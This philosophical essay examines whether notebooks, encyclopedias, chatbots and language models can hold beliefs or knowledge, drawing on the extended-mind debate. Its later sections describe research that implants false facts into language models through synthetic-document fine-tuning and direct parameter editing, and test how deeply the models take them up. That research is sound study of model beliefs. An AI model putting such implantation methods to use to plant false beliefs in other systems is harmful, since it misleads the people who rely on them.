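In Ludwig's version of the story, Otto buys a phone with internet access. Typing "MoMA New York" brings up the address faster and more reliably than his notebook does, and after a month he throws the notebook away. He didn't put the address into Google's database, so the past-endorsement criterion implies that he lost his belief that the museum is on 53rd Street by switching to a better way of looking up the address. Ludwig finds this hard to reconcile with a theory based on the claim that only the role of the information matters.

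Ludwig, however, describes a case without past endorsement. Laura checks basic facts on Wikipedia so habitually that she hardly notices doing it. She trusts it more than her own memory for birth dates, populations and coordinates, with good reason, and accepts what she finds. Ludwig concludes that she has millions of standing beliefs, including some about the birth dates of Moroccan politicians and the location of villages in southern Indonesia. He grants that they don't include Charles Darwin becoming secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, because she would have to scroll through a long article to find that. But they do include Darwin's birth date, which is in the first sentence, where she expects it.

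Pedersen and Bjerring argue in *All the (Many, Many) Things We Know* that requiring past endorsement doesn't prevent the explosion, even for those who accept that it excludes Inga's unnoticed memories. Their example is Lone, who spends a month copying information from reliable websites into a searchable document, consciously accepting each piece as she goes. She copies the capitals of the world in ten minutes, then adds 24 seasons of European football tables, a century of monthly temperatures in Copenhagen and the first 10,000 prime numbers. She relies on the document constantly and acts on it without hesitation, so she meets all four conditions. If her way of maintaining these beliefs is also reliable enough for knowledge, she knows every true item in the document.

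Lone would need nearly three hours to accept 10,000 primes one by one, at a second each. If she pastes the list instead, she accepts the list as a whole, or the website it came from. But Laura has accepted Wikipedia in that way too. Past endorsement therefore excludes very little unless it means accepting each item separately, which would limit anyone's store to what they have had time to consider.

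Pedersen and Bjerring accept the large result. They propose dividing the concept of belief into extended beliefs, which depend partly on things outside the person, and non-extended beliefs, which don't. Their shared role in explaining action unites the two kinds. Knowledge divides in the same way, so on this view Lone has extended knowledge of the capitals, while a geographer who has memorized them has non-extended knowledge. This position is consistent, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a quizmaster who confiscates phones and a travel agent who is hiring an assistant will still disagree about whether Lone knows the capitals.

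Others think the result is a reason to reject the theory. In *Extended knowledge overextended?*, Pedersen and Bjerring report an example from Åsa Wikforss, who asks whether someone who has downloaded everything there is to know about the Icelandic fishing industry believes that its exports came to 252 billion krónur in 2011. In a similar case from Katalin Farkas, a woman called Lotte carries a 37-volume history of Europe on an electronic reader and consults it whenever a question about English history comes up, yet it seems wrong to rank her with a historian.

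Wikforss replies that information is a belief only if it responds to evidence and interacts directly with the person's other beliefs and desires. A schoolgirl who believes that all birds can fly, and then learns that ostriches can't, drops the general belief at once. If Otto's notebook said that all birds can fly, he would have to correct the entry by hand. Pedersen and Bjerring answer that this excludes only today's notebooks and phones. They think that a brain implant that retrieved information from the internet as smoothly as memory does would bring the explosion back. It probably would, but the result would be much less embarrassing. If a woman could recall the Icelandic export figures as effortlessly as her own telephone number, and noticed at once when a newspaper misquoted them, few people would object to saying that she knew them.

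Lotte lacks that last ability. When a lecturer puts a battle in the wrong century, a historian notices the mistake, but Lotte has no reason to open her reader. In the terms of Elga and Rayo's access tables, her file supplies information when somebody asks a direct question, but not in the many other situations where a historian would draw on their knowledge. Laura is in the same position. If she reads a novel in which Darwin attends a ball in 1790, nineteen years before he was born, she will probably read on without noticing the error.

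Most of the encyclopedia arguably fails the constancy criterion, even before we consider endorsement. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, whereas Laura routinely acts without consulting Wikipedia. Pedersen and Bjerring would object that a person only has to rely on the resource as a whole, since Otto also has entries he never uses. But Otto opens his notebook for almost everything, so he is likely to find an entry when it matters. Constancy still doesn't rule out all of Laura's surprising beliefs. She can tell you within seconds when Darwin was born if you ask, so she resembles Jack, who can connect his neighbor with her apartment when he hears her name but not when he hears the number. This similarity suggests that many of Laura's extra beliefs are borderline, which makes it easier to accept that she has millions of them.

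### Maintainability

The more recent *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) adds a condition, maintainability, instead of removing one. The human part of the system must keep evaluating whether the other part is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible. If the other part stops being so, it is no longer part of the person's mind. Oliveira observes that the usual conditions seem to describe only the moment when a person finds a resource trustworthy and comes to depend on it. An AI system may change after that moment, whereas a notebook stays the same unless somebody writes in it. An AI system may also change its user. Oliveira cites research suggesting that recommendation systems can shift people's musical preferences without anyone having designed them to do so.

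This is sensible advice. Oliveira goes further and says that an AI system should have an off switch before anyone relies on it in this way, and that people should hold back from such systems until they understand them better. But a rule about what is safe to depend on is different from a condition for believing something. A man who has stopped questioning a dishonest adviser can still believe what the adviser told him. Maintainability doesn't help with the explosion either, since Lone could review her document every Sunday and still have all her primes.

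It is also in tension with automatic endorsement, since someone who constantly asks whether a source deserves trust isn't automatically accepting what it provides. The two conditions are compatible if the evaluation is only occasional and concerns the source in general. Gustav might compare the first fifty paintings with their copies, find that the app is dependable when he stands at the right distance, and then switch the copies off. Smart describes roughly this kind of history, in which automatic acceptance develops out of earlier checking.

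Otto may be unable to establish that his notebook is reliable. J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup raise this puzzle in *Extended Epistemology*. Checking the notebook against itself would be circular, and Otto can't rely on his memory of how well it has served him, because his memory is poor. If maintainability requires a well-founded judgment that the notebook is reliable, the original example of an extended mind fails it. A weaker version would require only that Otto would stop trusting the notebook if it let him down badly. Clark already seems to assume something like this when he says that a suspicious Otto who double-checks his entries no longer has the notebook as part of his mind.

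### Does Inga endorse her memories automatically?

All of this assumes that people accept what they retrieve from memory. In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) argues that psychologists have found otherwise, and that human memory fails both endorsement conditions.

Whether information enters a person's memory depends less on whether they believe it than on how relevant it seems and how they process it. People recognize words better if they thought about what the words meant rather than how they sounded, and they retain information better if they considered how it bears on survival. Neither effect requires belief. People also remember rumors, film plots and other people's mistakes, because these can be worth remembering. Michaelian concludes that memory isn't designed as a store for beliefs.

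People don't automatically accept what they retrieve from memory either. The mind monitors what it recalls, using cues such as how much detail a memory contains and how easily it came. Psychologists call this general ability metamemory. If Inga faintly recalls that the museum is on 57th Street, she may sense that the memory comes from a novel or a dream and discard it. On Michaelian's account, acceptance is one possible outcome of such monitoring, and people reject many of the memories they retrieve.

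Michaelian therefore tries out weaker conditions, which Otto still meets. For endorsement, they require that a person decide whether to accept what they retrieve, while trusting at least some of it, and that the store hold information according to its relevance to them. These conditions fit human memory better, but they no longer distinguish a memory from something merely consulted. A news app would meet them if it saved articles its owner was likely to want and the owner believed about half of them. Michaelian also finds them unsatisfactory, but because they ignore how much remembering changes the information retrieved.

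Inga meets the original condition for believing that the museum is on 53rd Street, because she would accept that particular memory when it came to her. She would fail, as would everyone else, if the condition required her to accept everything in her memory. Michaelian allows that some stored records count as standing beliefs, but because the person is separately disposed to endorse them, not simply because they are in memory.

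Monitoring a memory is different from checking it. When Inga remembers something clearly, the monitoring takes a fraction of a second and she doesn't notice it. She doesn't check the memory by asking herself whether to trust it or looking for further evidence. Clark's later wording, as Smart quotes it, compares the external resource with something "retrieved clearly from biological memory", and "clearly" leaves room for faint memories that people doubt. Endorsement can therefore be automatic even if memories are screened first, provided that the screening is part of how the person normally remembers.

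A store can contain any amount of falsehood and fiction and still hold beliefs, if something in the system reliably treats the accepted items differently from the rest. In other cases, one should therefore look for this difference in treatment.

### What a machine accepts

Such a difference is especially important for a language model, because its training text includes encyclopedias, detective stories, out-of-date timetables and arguments, and the same procedure adjusts the same parameters for all of them. Yet a model can continue a story in which Sherlock Holmes receives a visitor in Baker Street and, when asked directly, answer that Holmes never existed. Both responses draw on what it learned from text. If the model accepts one claim and not the other, the difference must lie in how it uses them, and there are at least three ways to describe that use.

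The simplest criterion for endorsement is assertion, meaning that a model endorses a claim if it states the claim in answer to a sincere question. This is easy to test, but people assert things they don't believe, out of politeness or because they are acting in a play. A model may likewise state something because the conversation seems to call for it. Assertion isn't necessary for endorsement either, since a chess engine that can only output moves cannot assert that a king is exposed, even when it plays on that basis.

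On a second reading, closer to the purpose Smart gives the condition, the system must act on the information without a further check. Suppose a user asks an assistant built on a language model to send a taxi to the museum. If the assistant enters "53rd Street" in the booking form straight away, it has relied on the address in its parameters. If it first searches the web and enters whatever it finds, it hasn't relied on that address, just as Otto doesn't rely on his notebook if he telephones the museum.

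Very simple programs meet this standard too easily, though. The search program in the museum example returns whatever line matches, and a booking program connected to it would send the taxi there because it can't do anything else. Acceptance means something only in a system that can also decline to use what it retrieves. A program that kept current addresses in one file and known errors in another, and sent taxis only to addresses in the first, would show a minimal form of acceptance, but it would still depend entirely on a person having sorted the files.

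The third reading is that a system endorses a claim if it keeps the claim when challenged. Suppose a model says the museum is on 53rd Street, and a user replies that it is on 51st. The model either apologizes and agrees or keeps its answer. A person who gave up an address at the first "Are you sure?" would hardly seem to have believed it. But if the user produced a recent announcement that the museum had moved, a model that still insisted on 53rd Street would be worse at believing than one that changed its answer. A useful test has to distinguish pressure from evidence, which is difficult because the model receives only text in both cases.

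Acting on a retrieved claim without checking it seems the best of the three tests of endorsement, because it connects the stored fact to behavior, which is the purpose of the condition. Keeping the claim under challenge matters because a claim that is dropped under the slightest pressure can guide action only in the unusual circumstances where nothing challenges it. Assertion is useful evidence that a system would do either.

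### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can test such ideas by giving a model a false fact and seeing how the model uses it. Stewart Slocum and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply language models believe implanted facts. They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The simplest is to state it in the model's instructions. Another is to directly edit the model's parameters where the relevant fact seems to be stored. In the third, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that take the false fact for granted, and the researchers continue training the target model on them.

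The team then measured what they call belief depth in three ways. They tested whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, including rough numerical estimates several logical steps away from it. They also tested whether the model stands by the fact when it scrutinizes its own answers or when someone challenges it directly. Finally, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether the model represents the implanted fact the way it represents things it had already learned.

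The museum example illustrates the first measure. Suppose researchers have implanted in a model the claim that the museum is on 51st Street. Repeating "51st Street" on request would show little. But suppose someone asks how long it takes to walk to the museum from 42nd Street, without mentioning its address. A model that has really taken in the new address should base its estimate on nine blocks, not eleven.

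Instructions and direct editing failed to implant facts deeply. Synthetic documents often succeeded, and the resulting facts behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge. However, implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were brittle, and the probes could distinguish them from what the model had learned in the ordinary way.

These experiments are the closest parallel to the tampered notebook, and they favor the view that past endorsement isn't required. Nobody asked the model to accept the new fact, but in the successful cases it used and defended it. The model didn't endorse its true facts either, because pre-training adjusts parameters without the model ever considering a claim and accepting it. A strict requirement of past endorsement would therefore exclude everything a model learned in pre-training, including the museum's address and the boiling point of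 water, however well it could use those facts.

If a model simply absorbed whatever its latest training text repeated, a claim that contradicts basic physics would have gone in as easily as a wrong address. It didn't, so what a model has already learned seems to affect how firmly it takes up something new. That isn't yet evidence of a separate mark of acceptance, since the implausible claim may be weak only because much else in the model pushes its answers the other way. For a functionalist, this may be enough to count as marking, since Inga's doubts about 57th Street might work in a similar way.

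Resistance to challenge and use in distant tasks are better evidence of endorsement than probe results, because these tests measure the model's own behavior. A probe shows that a researcher can read a difference off the model's internal activity, but the rest of the model may not use that difference.

### A chatbot as a notebook

People now ask chatbots many of the questions that Otto uses his notebook to answer, which raises the issue of whether what a chatbot would answer can be part of what its user believes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that it can't if the user is sensible, and they describe a well-used model as "consulted, not extended". Their reason is that users should not automatically endorse the output of language models, which in work from 2024 stated their confidence as between 80 and 100 percent whether or not they were right.

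The argument has the awkward implication that a careless user who accepts everything meets the condition and has an extended mind, while a careful one doesn't. Carelessness seems to be common. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they used generative AI, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But this implication is less absurd than it sounds, because the condition is about belief, and the careless user may have more beliefs but know less. Margondai and colleagues prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's notion of an "AI extender", which doesn't require automatic endorsement.

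Clark is more hopeful. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources, and that generative AI continues this history. He wants people to become better at judging what to rely on and when. Margondai and colleagues report that he has also argued, with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes, that language models which retrieve documents before answering structurally resemble the extended mind.

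The two positions are closer than they appear, because a user can trust some of a chatbot's answers without trusting all of them. An experienced user may accept what it says about the address of a famous museum but look up every legal citation it produces. Her habits work like Gustav's gate. If we know them, we can predict that she will go to 53rd Street if the chatbot gives that address, but won't file a lawsuit based on its citations alone. As models become more accurate, users can reasonably accept more kinds of answer without checking. The automatic endorsement criterion is therefore a good reason to exclude many of a chatbot's answers, but not to exclude chatbots altogether.

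A bigger difference is that a chatbot composes its answer when someone asks, whereas Otto's notebook contains "53rd Street" before he opens it. If a chatbot would give different streets for different wordings of the same question, there is no particular address its user could have believed beforehand, however readily she would accept any of them. Gertler's demon had the same defect, since it decided what Elsa would think only when it supplied the thought.

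This matters less for answers that stay the same across wordings, and even less for a chatbot that searches its user's own notes. Suppose Otto photographs every page of his notebook and asks such a system where the museum is. He wrote the entry himself, it was there before he asked, and he accepts the reply. If the system quotes his entry, little differs from using the notebook except the speed. If it combines several entries into a summary he never wrote, he has endorsed the entries but not the summary, and what he believed before asking depends on whether the system would have combined them the same way each time.

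## How closely must a system resemble human memory?

Clark and Chalmers's argument requires Otto's notebook entry to have the same role as Inga's memory. Whether it does depends on how detailed the description of that role is. In a rough description, both are stored records that lead their owners to 53rd Street when they want to see an exhibition. A more detailed description would add that Inga's memory fades without use and can get mixed up with another museum's address, neither of which happens to ink on a page.

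Philosophers call the level of detail in which a functional role is described its grain. Very different systems can share a role if the grain is coarse, but fewer can as it becomes finer. Without an independent reason for choosing a grain, people can therefore pick a coarse one if they want to count a notebook or a language model as holding beliefs, and a fine one if they don't.

### Rupert's case for a fine grain

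In 2004 the philosopher Robert Rupert argued that human memory has features that notebooks need not share, such as interference between old and new associations. In a standard experiment, people memorize a list of married couples until they can give the wife's name on hearing the husband's. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. They learn these much more slowly than they would learn a list of entirely new names, because each husband's name still brings his former wife's to mind.

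Another feature is the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produced part of it themselves. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had one group read sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball" for "cow" and "ball". A second group made up its own sentences. When the experimenters later gave only the first word of each pair, the second group recalled significantly more of the missing words.

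Someone with a notepad would show neither effect. They would write down "John, Mary" as easily as they had written "John, Sally", and their answers would be the same whoever had composed the sentence about the cow. Rupert allowed that someone might design a notebook with similar quirks, but people who rely on their own memories can't avoid them. He concluded that notebooks and human memories are different kinds of thing for scientific purposes. A category broad enough to cover both would include anything that stores and retrieves information, and would explain very little.

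Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa make a similar argument. Human memory shows regularities, such as better recall of the beginning and end of a list than of the middle. Adams and Aizawa put the chance of finding interesting regularities that cover people's use of notebooks, photo albums and electronic organizers at "slim to none". Clark replies that nobody can know this without empirical research. He adds that the processes inside the head may be just as varied, since conscious seeing seems to work quite differently from the unconscious use of vision to guide fine movements.

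Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, goes further and treats the differences as an advantage. External records are useful because they are stable in ways that memories aren't, so a theory of how people think with them should expect the two to differ. This explains why Otto carries a notebook but not why the notebook is part of his mind, and Rowlands accepts that showing it is part of his mind requires a separate criterion.

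Rupert's effects give odd results when used to test machines for memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave small neural networks a version of the two-list task. After learning the second list, the networks had lost almost all of the first, whereas people in a comparable experiment still remembered about half. A database would have kept both lists intact. If interference were a mark of genuine memory, the networks would meet the standard better than the database because they retained less of what they had learned.

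### Wheeler's extended functionalism

Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, objects that Rupert lets the peculiarities of human memory decide what counts as memory at all. Suppose a woman's memory is entirely inside her head and works well, but doesn't show the generation effect. Psychologists would be eager to study her, and would say she had an unusual memory, not that she had none. The lack of a generation effect therefore can't be a reason to exclude a notebook. The example also suggests that the broad category of memory is useful, because psychologists would rely on it in deciding to study her.

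Wheeler defends what Clark calls extended functionalism. Functionalist definitions of mental states usually refer to sensory inputs and bodily behavior, which seems to confine the mind to the body. Wheeler refers instead to the inputs, outputs and other states of a *system*, and leaves open where the system ends.

Rowlands worried that this debate would end in stalemate. Rupert assumes a fine-grained functionalism and Wheeler a coarse-grained one, so each can accuse the other of assuming the answer. Wheeler thinks the case of the unusual woman avoids the stalemate, because people can agree that she has a memory before they have any opinion about notebooks.

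This works against any single effect, but a woman who lacked all the usual features of human memory would be a less obvious case. Clark offers some support by noting that cognitive scientists widely accepted a picture of the mind as a store of text and rules for many years, and as far as he knows, nobody inferred that people don't think. However, Wheeler's example is about memory, while the museum argument is about belief. In a comment on the blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf suggests that a memory may be just an accessible trace of information, while a belief requires more.

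Wheeler allows that the coarse grain may not always be right. Neural networks can often respond sensibly to inputs unlike those they were trained on, and when damaged, their performance tends to decline gradually instead of collapsing. These abilities may depend on the detailed mathematical relations between a network's units. If thinking requires such abilities, then the fine detail matters. Wheeler adds that a device outside the body could have the same detail, so requiring a fine grain doesn't automatically favor the brain.

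One way to choose the level of detail, then, is to include a feature in the role if a state couldn't function as a belief without it. Interference probably doesn't meet this test. But it occurs in networks because they store many associations in the same parameters. This overlap also helps them apply what they have learned to new cases, so it may matter to belief even if the forgetting it causes does not.

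### Sprevak's Martian

In 2009 Mark Sprevak gave an independent argument for defining mental states at a coarse grain. A Martian could surely have a mind even if it had green slime instead of neurons. Its pains might fade at a different rate from ours, and its reaction times and learning might differ too. If having a mind required the fine details of human psychology, the Martian would not have a mind. To avoid this result, functionalists have to use a coarse grain.

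Suppose a man's desktop computer has a program that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future, and he has never run it. A Martian might have a process in its head that uses the same algorithm, and might never have run it either. Sprevak thinks we would count that process as part of the Martian's mind. Under the parity principle, location makes no difference, so the unused program is also part of the man's mind.

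Clark and Chalmers's four conditions would exclude the program, but it is hard to justify applying them to the man and not to the Martian. If a Martian were born with a store of facts that it had never consciously accepted and rarely consulted, we might still say it believed them. Sprevak concluded that functionalism doesn't allow the modest extension Clark and Chalmers wanted. It implies that minds extend almost everywhere, which he took to be evidence against functionalism. That conclusion would damage the case for machine belief much more than the case for Otto, because the case for machine belief rests mainly on functionalism.

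Wheeler answers that Sprevak relies on a stronger intuition than the one he states. A creature made of slime could plausibly have a mind, but it doesn't follow that everything in its head is part of that mind. If the calendar program isn't mental when it runs on a desktop computer, it doesn't become mental by running inside a skull. Wheeler admits in a note, however, that people's judgments depend on which case they consider first. They will probably count the process as mental if they start with the Martian, but probably not if they start with the desktop computer.

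Settling this would require an account of what makes a process cognitive wherever it occurs. Wheeler calls for one but doesn't provide it in his reply. Walter (2010), in *Cognitive extension*, argues that the parity argument needs such an account to succeed, but becomes unnecessary once we have one. This seems right. If we knew what made a process cognitive, we could check the notebook directly without imagining it in someone's head.

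*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* offers another way out by separating what makes a state psychological from what makes it a belief. The Martian must have psychological states, but they needn't be beliefs in the human sense, which may require particular connections to consciousness or deliberate judgment. A notebook entry may lack those connections, and it isn't connected to a Martian's other states at all. *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* likewise denies that everyday functionalism has the consequences Clark and Sprevak draw from it.

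This reply defends functionalism against the calendar program example, but it implies that a language model, like the Martian, could have psychological states of its own without having any human kind of belief. We could still compare what its states do with what beliefs do, one ability at a time.

### Integration with everything else

One of the most important abilities is combining a stored item with other information. In 1978 Stephen Stich used this ability to distinguish beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which carry information and affect beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Suppose a linguist believes that if English speakers store a certain grammatical rule, Noam Chomsky's theory is wrong. Her own brain stores the rule, and she relies on it whenever she speaks. Yet she doesn't conclude that Chomsky is wrong, because she can't use the rule in her general reasoning.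 If she *believed* that English speakers store it, she would draw the conclusion immediately.

A grammatical rule is in constant use and quickly available to the processes that produce a speaker's sentences, but it is cut off from nearly everything else she thinks. Constant use and quick access therefore aren't enough for belief. The same problem arises for a chess engine whose calculation that a king is exposed can influence only its next move.

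In *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, Weiskopf (2008) objects to the Otto example by appealing to how beliefs are integrated. When one belief changes, related beliefs usually change with it. Someone who believes that Sam and Max are married will normally also believe that they live at the same address, and will probably revise the second belief on hearing that they have divorced. People make most of these adjustments quickly and without noticing.

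Weiskopf's main example is Waldo, who has occasional memory lapses and writes in a notebook what he expects to forget. The notebook lists the museum's address as 53rd Street. He later learns that the museum has been torn down, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also remembered that the museum café makes a good latte, he would stop believing it or put it in the past tense, but the same sentence in his notebook would stay unchanged.

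Otto's situation is worse, since he might have the museum's address on page 10 and news of its demolition on page 20. If both entries are beliefs, he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists. Anyone who saw the two sentences side by side would notice the conflict. As Otto writes more, his notebook becomes more useful but is also likely to contain more such conflicts.

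Waldo's case is less damaging to the extended-mind thesis than Otto's. If Waldo opens his notebook and reads the address, he will probably remember the demolition and stay home. He combines the two facts when he needs them, though not when he learns the second. Otto can do this only if he happens to read both pages. A system can keep its information consistent either by updating its records or by comparing them when it uses them, and Weiskopf agrees that the mechanism doesn't matter. He accepts that someone could check every page after each new entry, but doubts that anyone does. He also imagines Wanda, whose portable memory device connects directly to her brain and updates along with her other memories. Its contents would be much better candidates for beliefs.

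People do not perfectly integrate what they know either. A man may know that his sister has moved and still drive to her old house. The integration requirement must therefore be a matter of degree, since failing to connect information is a lapse for the man but normal for a notebook.

Clark concedes that entries in Otto's notebook aren't reorganized and merged as human memories are, but he thinks only their effect after retrieval matters. Terry Dartnall had objected that a chip containing a treatise on nuclear physics wouldn't make its owner knowledgeable about the subject. Clark responds that people can memorize a Latin text without understanding it, and that we still count this as some kind of knowledge. But these people know only the words. They can't draw any conclusions from what the text says, so they don't believe it, and the example seems to support Dartnall.

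Integrating information amounts to belief only if the integration is broad and affects what the system does. If someone changes one number in a spreadsheet, the program recalculates every total that depends on it, more reliably than any person would. But the spreadsheet doesn't act on the totals, and it makes only the connections written into its formulas.

### Editing one fact in a language model

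Researchers can test integration directly in language models by changing one fact and seeing what happens to the others. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for finding the part of a model most involved in recalling a fact and making a small, calculated change to its parameters there. In their best-known example, the altered model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Later tests looked at the consequences of such edits, often called ripple effects. If an edit gives Britain a new prime minister, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but did very badly on questions that combined it with another fact. The same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits, checking, for example, whether a model edited to say that someone is Johnny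 Depp's son could also name the son's siblings. The editing methods often failed to produce such changes consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without altering the model, worked better.

The 2025 experiments by Slocum and colleagues fit this pattern, since direct editing did much worse than training on synthetic documents. Stating the fact in the prompt also failed. This is compatible with Cohen's result because Slocum's team also challenged the models on the new fact, and a model can work out the consequences of a statement in its prompt but still abandon the statement when challenged.

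The failed edits don't show that language models fail to integrate what they know, because an edit bypasses the process by which a model normally learns. If a surgeon could alter the few connections in Inga's brain that made her say "53rd Street", she might say "51st Street" and still walk to 53rd, which would show that the surgeon had changed her answer but not her belief. Similarly, the failed edits suggest that a model can state a fact without being able to use it, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has integrated the fact.

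A model may also answer correctly without having integrated the implanted fact. Synthetic documents that describe a world in which the museum is on 51st Street may also mention nearby shops and walking times, and a model trained on them could learn each detail directly instead of inferring it from the address. To rule this out, researchers have to ask about consequences that none of the documents contains. The estimation tasks that Slocum's team used are several steps removed from the implanted fact, so they are better evidence of integration than questions about the museum's neighbors.

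A deployed model also resembles Waldo. Suppose its parameters contain the museum's address and a user tells it that the museum has been demolished. For the rest of the conversation, the model can integrate this news with what it learned in training, but its parameters don't change. Unless the surrounding software saves the news, the next user may get directions to 53rd Street.

### Coupling and borrowed meaning

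Adams and Aizawa also object to Otto's notebook on grounds that would apply even if its entries updated perfectly. They say the most common mistake among defenders of the extended mind is to conclude that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it is coupled to the thinker, meaning that the two regularly affect each other. In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, they deny that ordinary cases like Otto's are examples of extended minds, but not that minds could extend, a possibility many functionalists would accept.

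Rowlands replies that the defenders are arguing that something people used to regard as an aid to thought is part of it, which isn't the same as confusing the two. Their argument depends on a good criterion for what is cognitive. His own criterion requires, among other things, that a process belong to a subject and make information available that wasn't before. This reply and Clark's comparison of the notebook with a single neuron meet the charge of bad logic, but the defenders still have to show, by comparing functions, that the notebook is part of a mind in the way a neuron is.

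The objection has little force against facts stored in a language model's parameters. The parameters are an essential part of the model and determine every step of its computation, rather than being a separate store that it consults. The objection is more relevant to a model that searches a separate collection of documents before it answers. A fast, always-connected search program doesn't by itself make those documents part of what the model holds.

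Adams and Aizawa's other objection is about meaning. The marks "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because people have agreed to use them that way. Philosophers call this derived content. According to Adams and Aizawa, a thought about the street doesn't get its meaning from any convention. If mental states must have underived content, the notebook entry isn't a mental state.

Clark doubts that the distinction between derived and underived content is clear, but argues that it wouldn't exclude Otto's notebook anyway. Someone can solve a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles. By convention, the overlap stands for the members two sets share, but the image is still part of the person's thinking. Clark also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them later, and says that we would count these pictures as part of their memory. On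 his view, a conventional symbol can be part of a cognitive process if it is suitably connected to states with underived content. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear to what extent each part of a cognitive process must have underived content.

This defense works for Otto because he already has thoughts that the marks can connect to. A search program with a directory has only the marks, so Clark's reply doesn't work for it.

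A trained model is harder to classify. The words it receives and produces have conventional meanings, but nobody assigned meanings to its parameters or its internal activity, which training shaped to predict text. If an internal state can be about a street because of what causes it and what it does, some of the model's states might have content that isn't derived in the way a notebook's is. Learning about the street from other people's sentences can't be what makes the model's content derived, though a critic could say that it borrowed the meaning along with the words. People also learn from others' sentences about places they have never seen, and their thoughts about those places are still their own. Adams and Aizawa thought that only brains had underived content, but whether a model could have it depends on what produces such content, which philosophers still dispute.

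### A table of right answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would behave perfectly without any of this internal organization. The machine has a table of every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible reply to each. It finds the conversation so far and prints the reply next to it. Suppose all the replies about the museum are also correct. If correct behavior were enough for knowledge, the machine would know where the museum is.

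Nobody could build a machine that looks up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates the table's size for conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible sequences. A reply of 100 words takes about 1,300 bits, so the whole table would need roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the table's size doesn't explain what the machine would lack if it did exist.

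Choi's explanation is that the table memorizes and doesn't generalize. Choi defines a system's intelligence density as

log₂(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits.

A multiplication table with 100 entries of 7 bits each has a density of log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01, and Block's table has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Choi says a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit. The rules of long multiplication meet this condition because the same few rules work for numbers of any size. A table doesn't meet it because it needs a new entry for each new problem.

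The condition suits arithmetic better than addresses. No rule generates the addresses of the world's museums, so knowing more of them requires storing more. Inga's knowledge of one address would count as memorization on this account, yet it is a standard example of something a person knows, so something else must distinguish Inga from the table.

Inga uses one stored address to give directions, estimate a walking time and notice a mistake in a guidebook. In Block's table, the replies to "Where is the museum?" and "How far is it from 42nd Street?" are separate entries. If an engineer changed "53rd" to "51st" in the first, the second would stay the same.

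Conversation alone wouldn't reveal this. If a user told the machine that the museum had moved, its later replies would reflect the news, because the table has a different entry for every possible history of the conversation. The machine would pass any test of integration short enough to fit in the table. Someone who judged belief only by how well attributing it predicts behavior would have to count the machine as a believer, but a functionalist wouldn't, even at a coarse grain, because no single state in the machine guides its various replies about the museum. The role of a belief must include at least this much internal structure, though it needn't include the generation effect.

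A language model can't be a table of this kind. Even with ten trillion parameters of 16 bits each, it would have only 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so it has to use the same parameters to answer a vast number of questions. But its answers about the museum may not all depend on the same stored address. It may have learned "53rd Street" as the usual ending of one common sentence and the walking time from 42nd Street as the ending of another. In that case, it would resemble Block's table on this one subject, and changing the first answer wouldn't change the second.

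## What turns stored information into knowledge

If a language model drew on one stored address for all its answers about the museum, it would have much of what a belief requires. It might still not know where the museum is. Twin Otto meets all four notebook conditions but lacks this knowledge because the address in his notebook is wrong.

### Truth, justification and luck

Knowledge requires truth, which depends on the world as well as on the knower. If the museum moved tonight, Inga, Otto and the model would all stop knowing its address, although nothing in her brain, his notebook or the model's parameters had changed. Inspecting only the system therefore can't show that it knows an address.

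The traditional analysis also requires justification, which William lacked when he felt certain about his coin. Otto usually has it, because he copies addresses from sources he has good reason to trust.

But a belief can be true and justified and still be right by luck. Suppose Otto copies the museum's address from the city's official visitor leaflet, which has been accurate for years. The printer of this year's edition lost the manuscript and made up the street numbers, but happened to choose the correct one, 53, for the museum. Otto consciously accepts the address, writes it down and relies on it from then on, so he meets all four notebook conditions. His belief is true, and he has a good reason for it. Yet it seems wrong to say that he knows where the museum is, because he would have written down whatever number the printer had invented.

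Inga would not know the address either if she had memorized it from the same leaflet. The problem is how she and Otto got the address. Past endorsement is the only notebook condition that concerns this, and it requires Otto to have accepted the address but not to have had good grounds for doing so. A language model would have the same problem if it learned a small gallery's address from a single web page that made the address up and happened to be right.

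### Reliable processes

Reliabilists require a belief to come from a reliable process instead of requiring the believer to have reasons for it. In the simple version that Pedersen and Bjerring use, someone knows a proposition if they believe it, it is true, and a reliable process formed or sustained the belief. A process is reliable if it mostly produces true beliefs. This theory suits machines better than one that requires knowers to be able to state their reasons.

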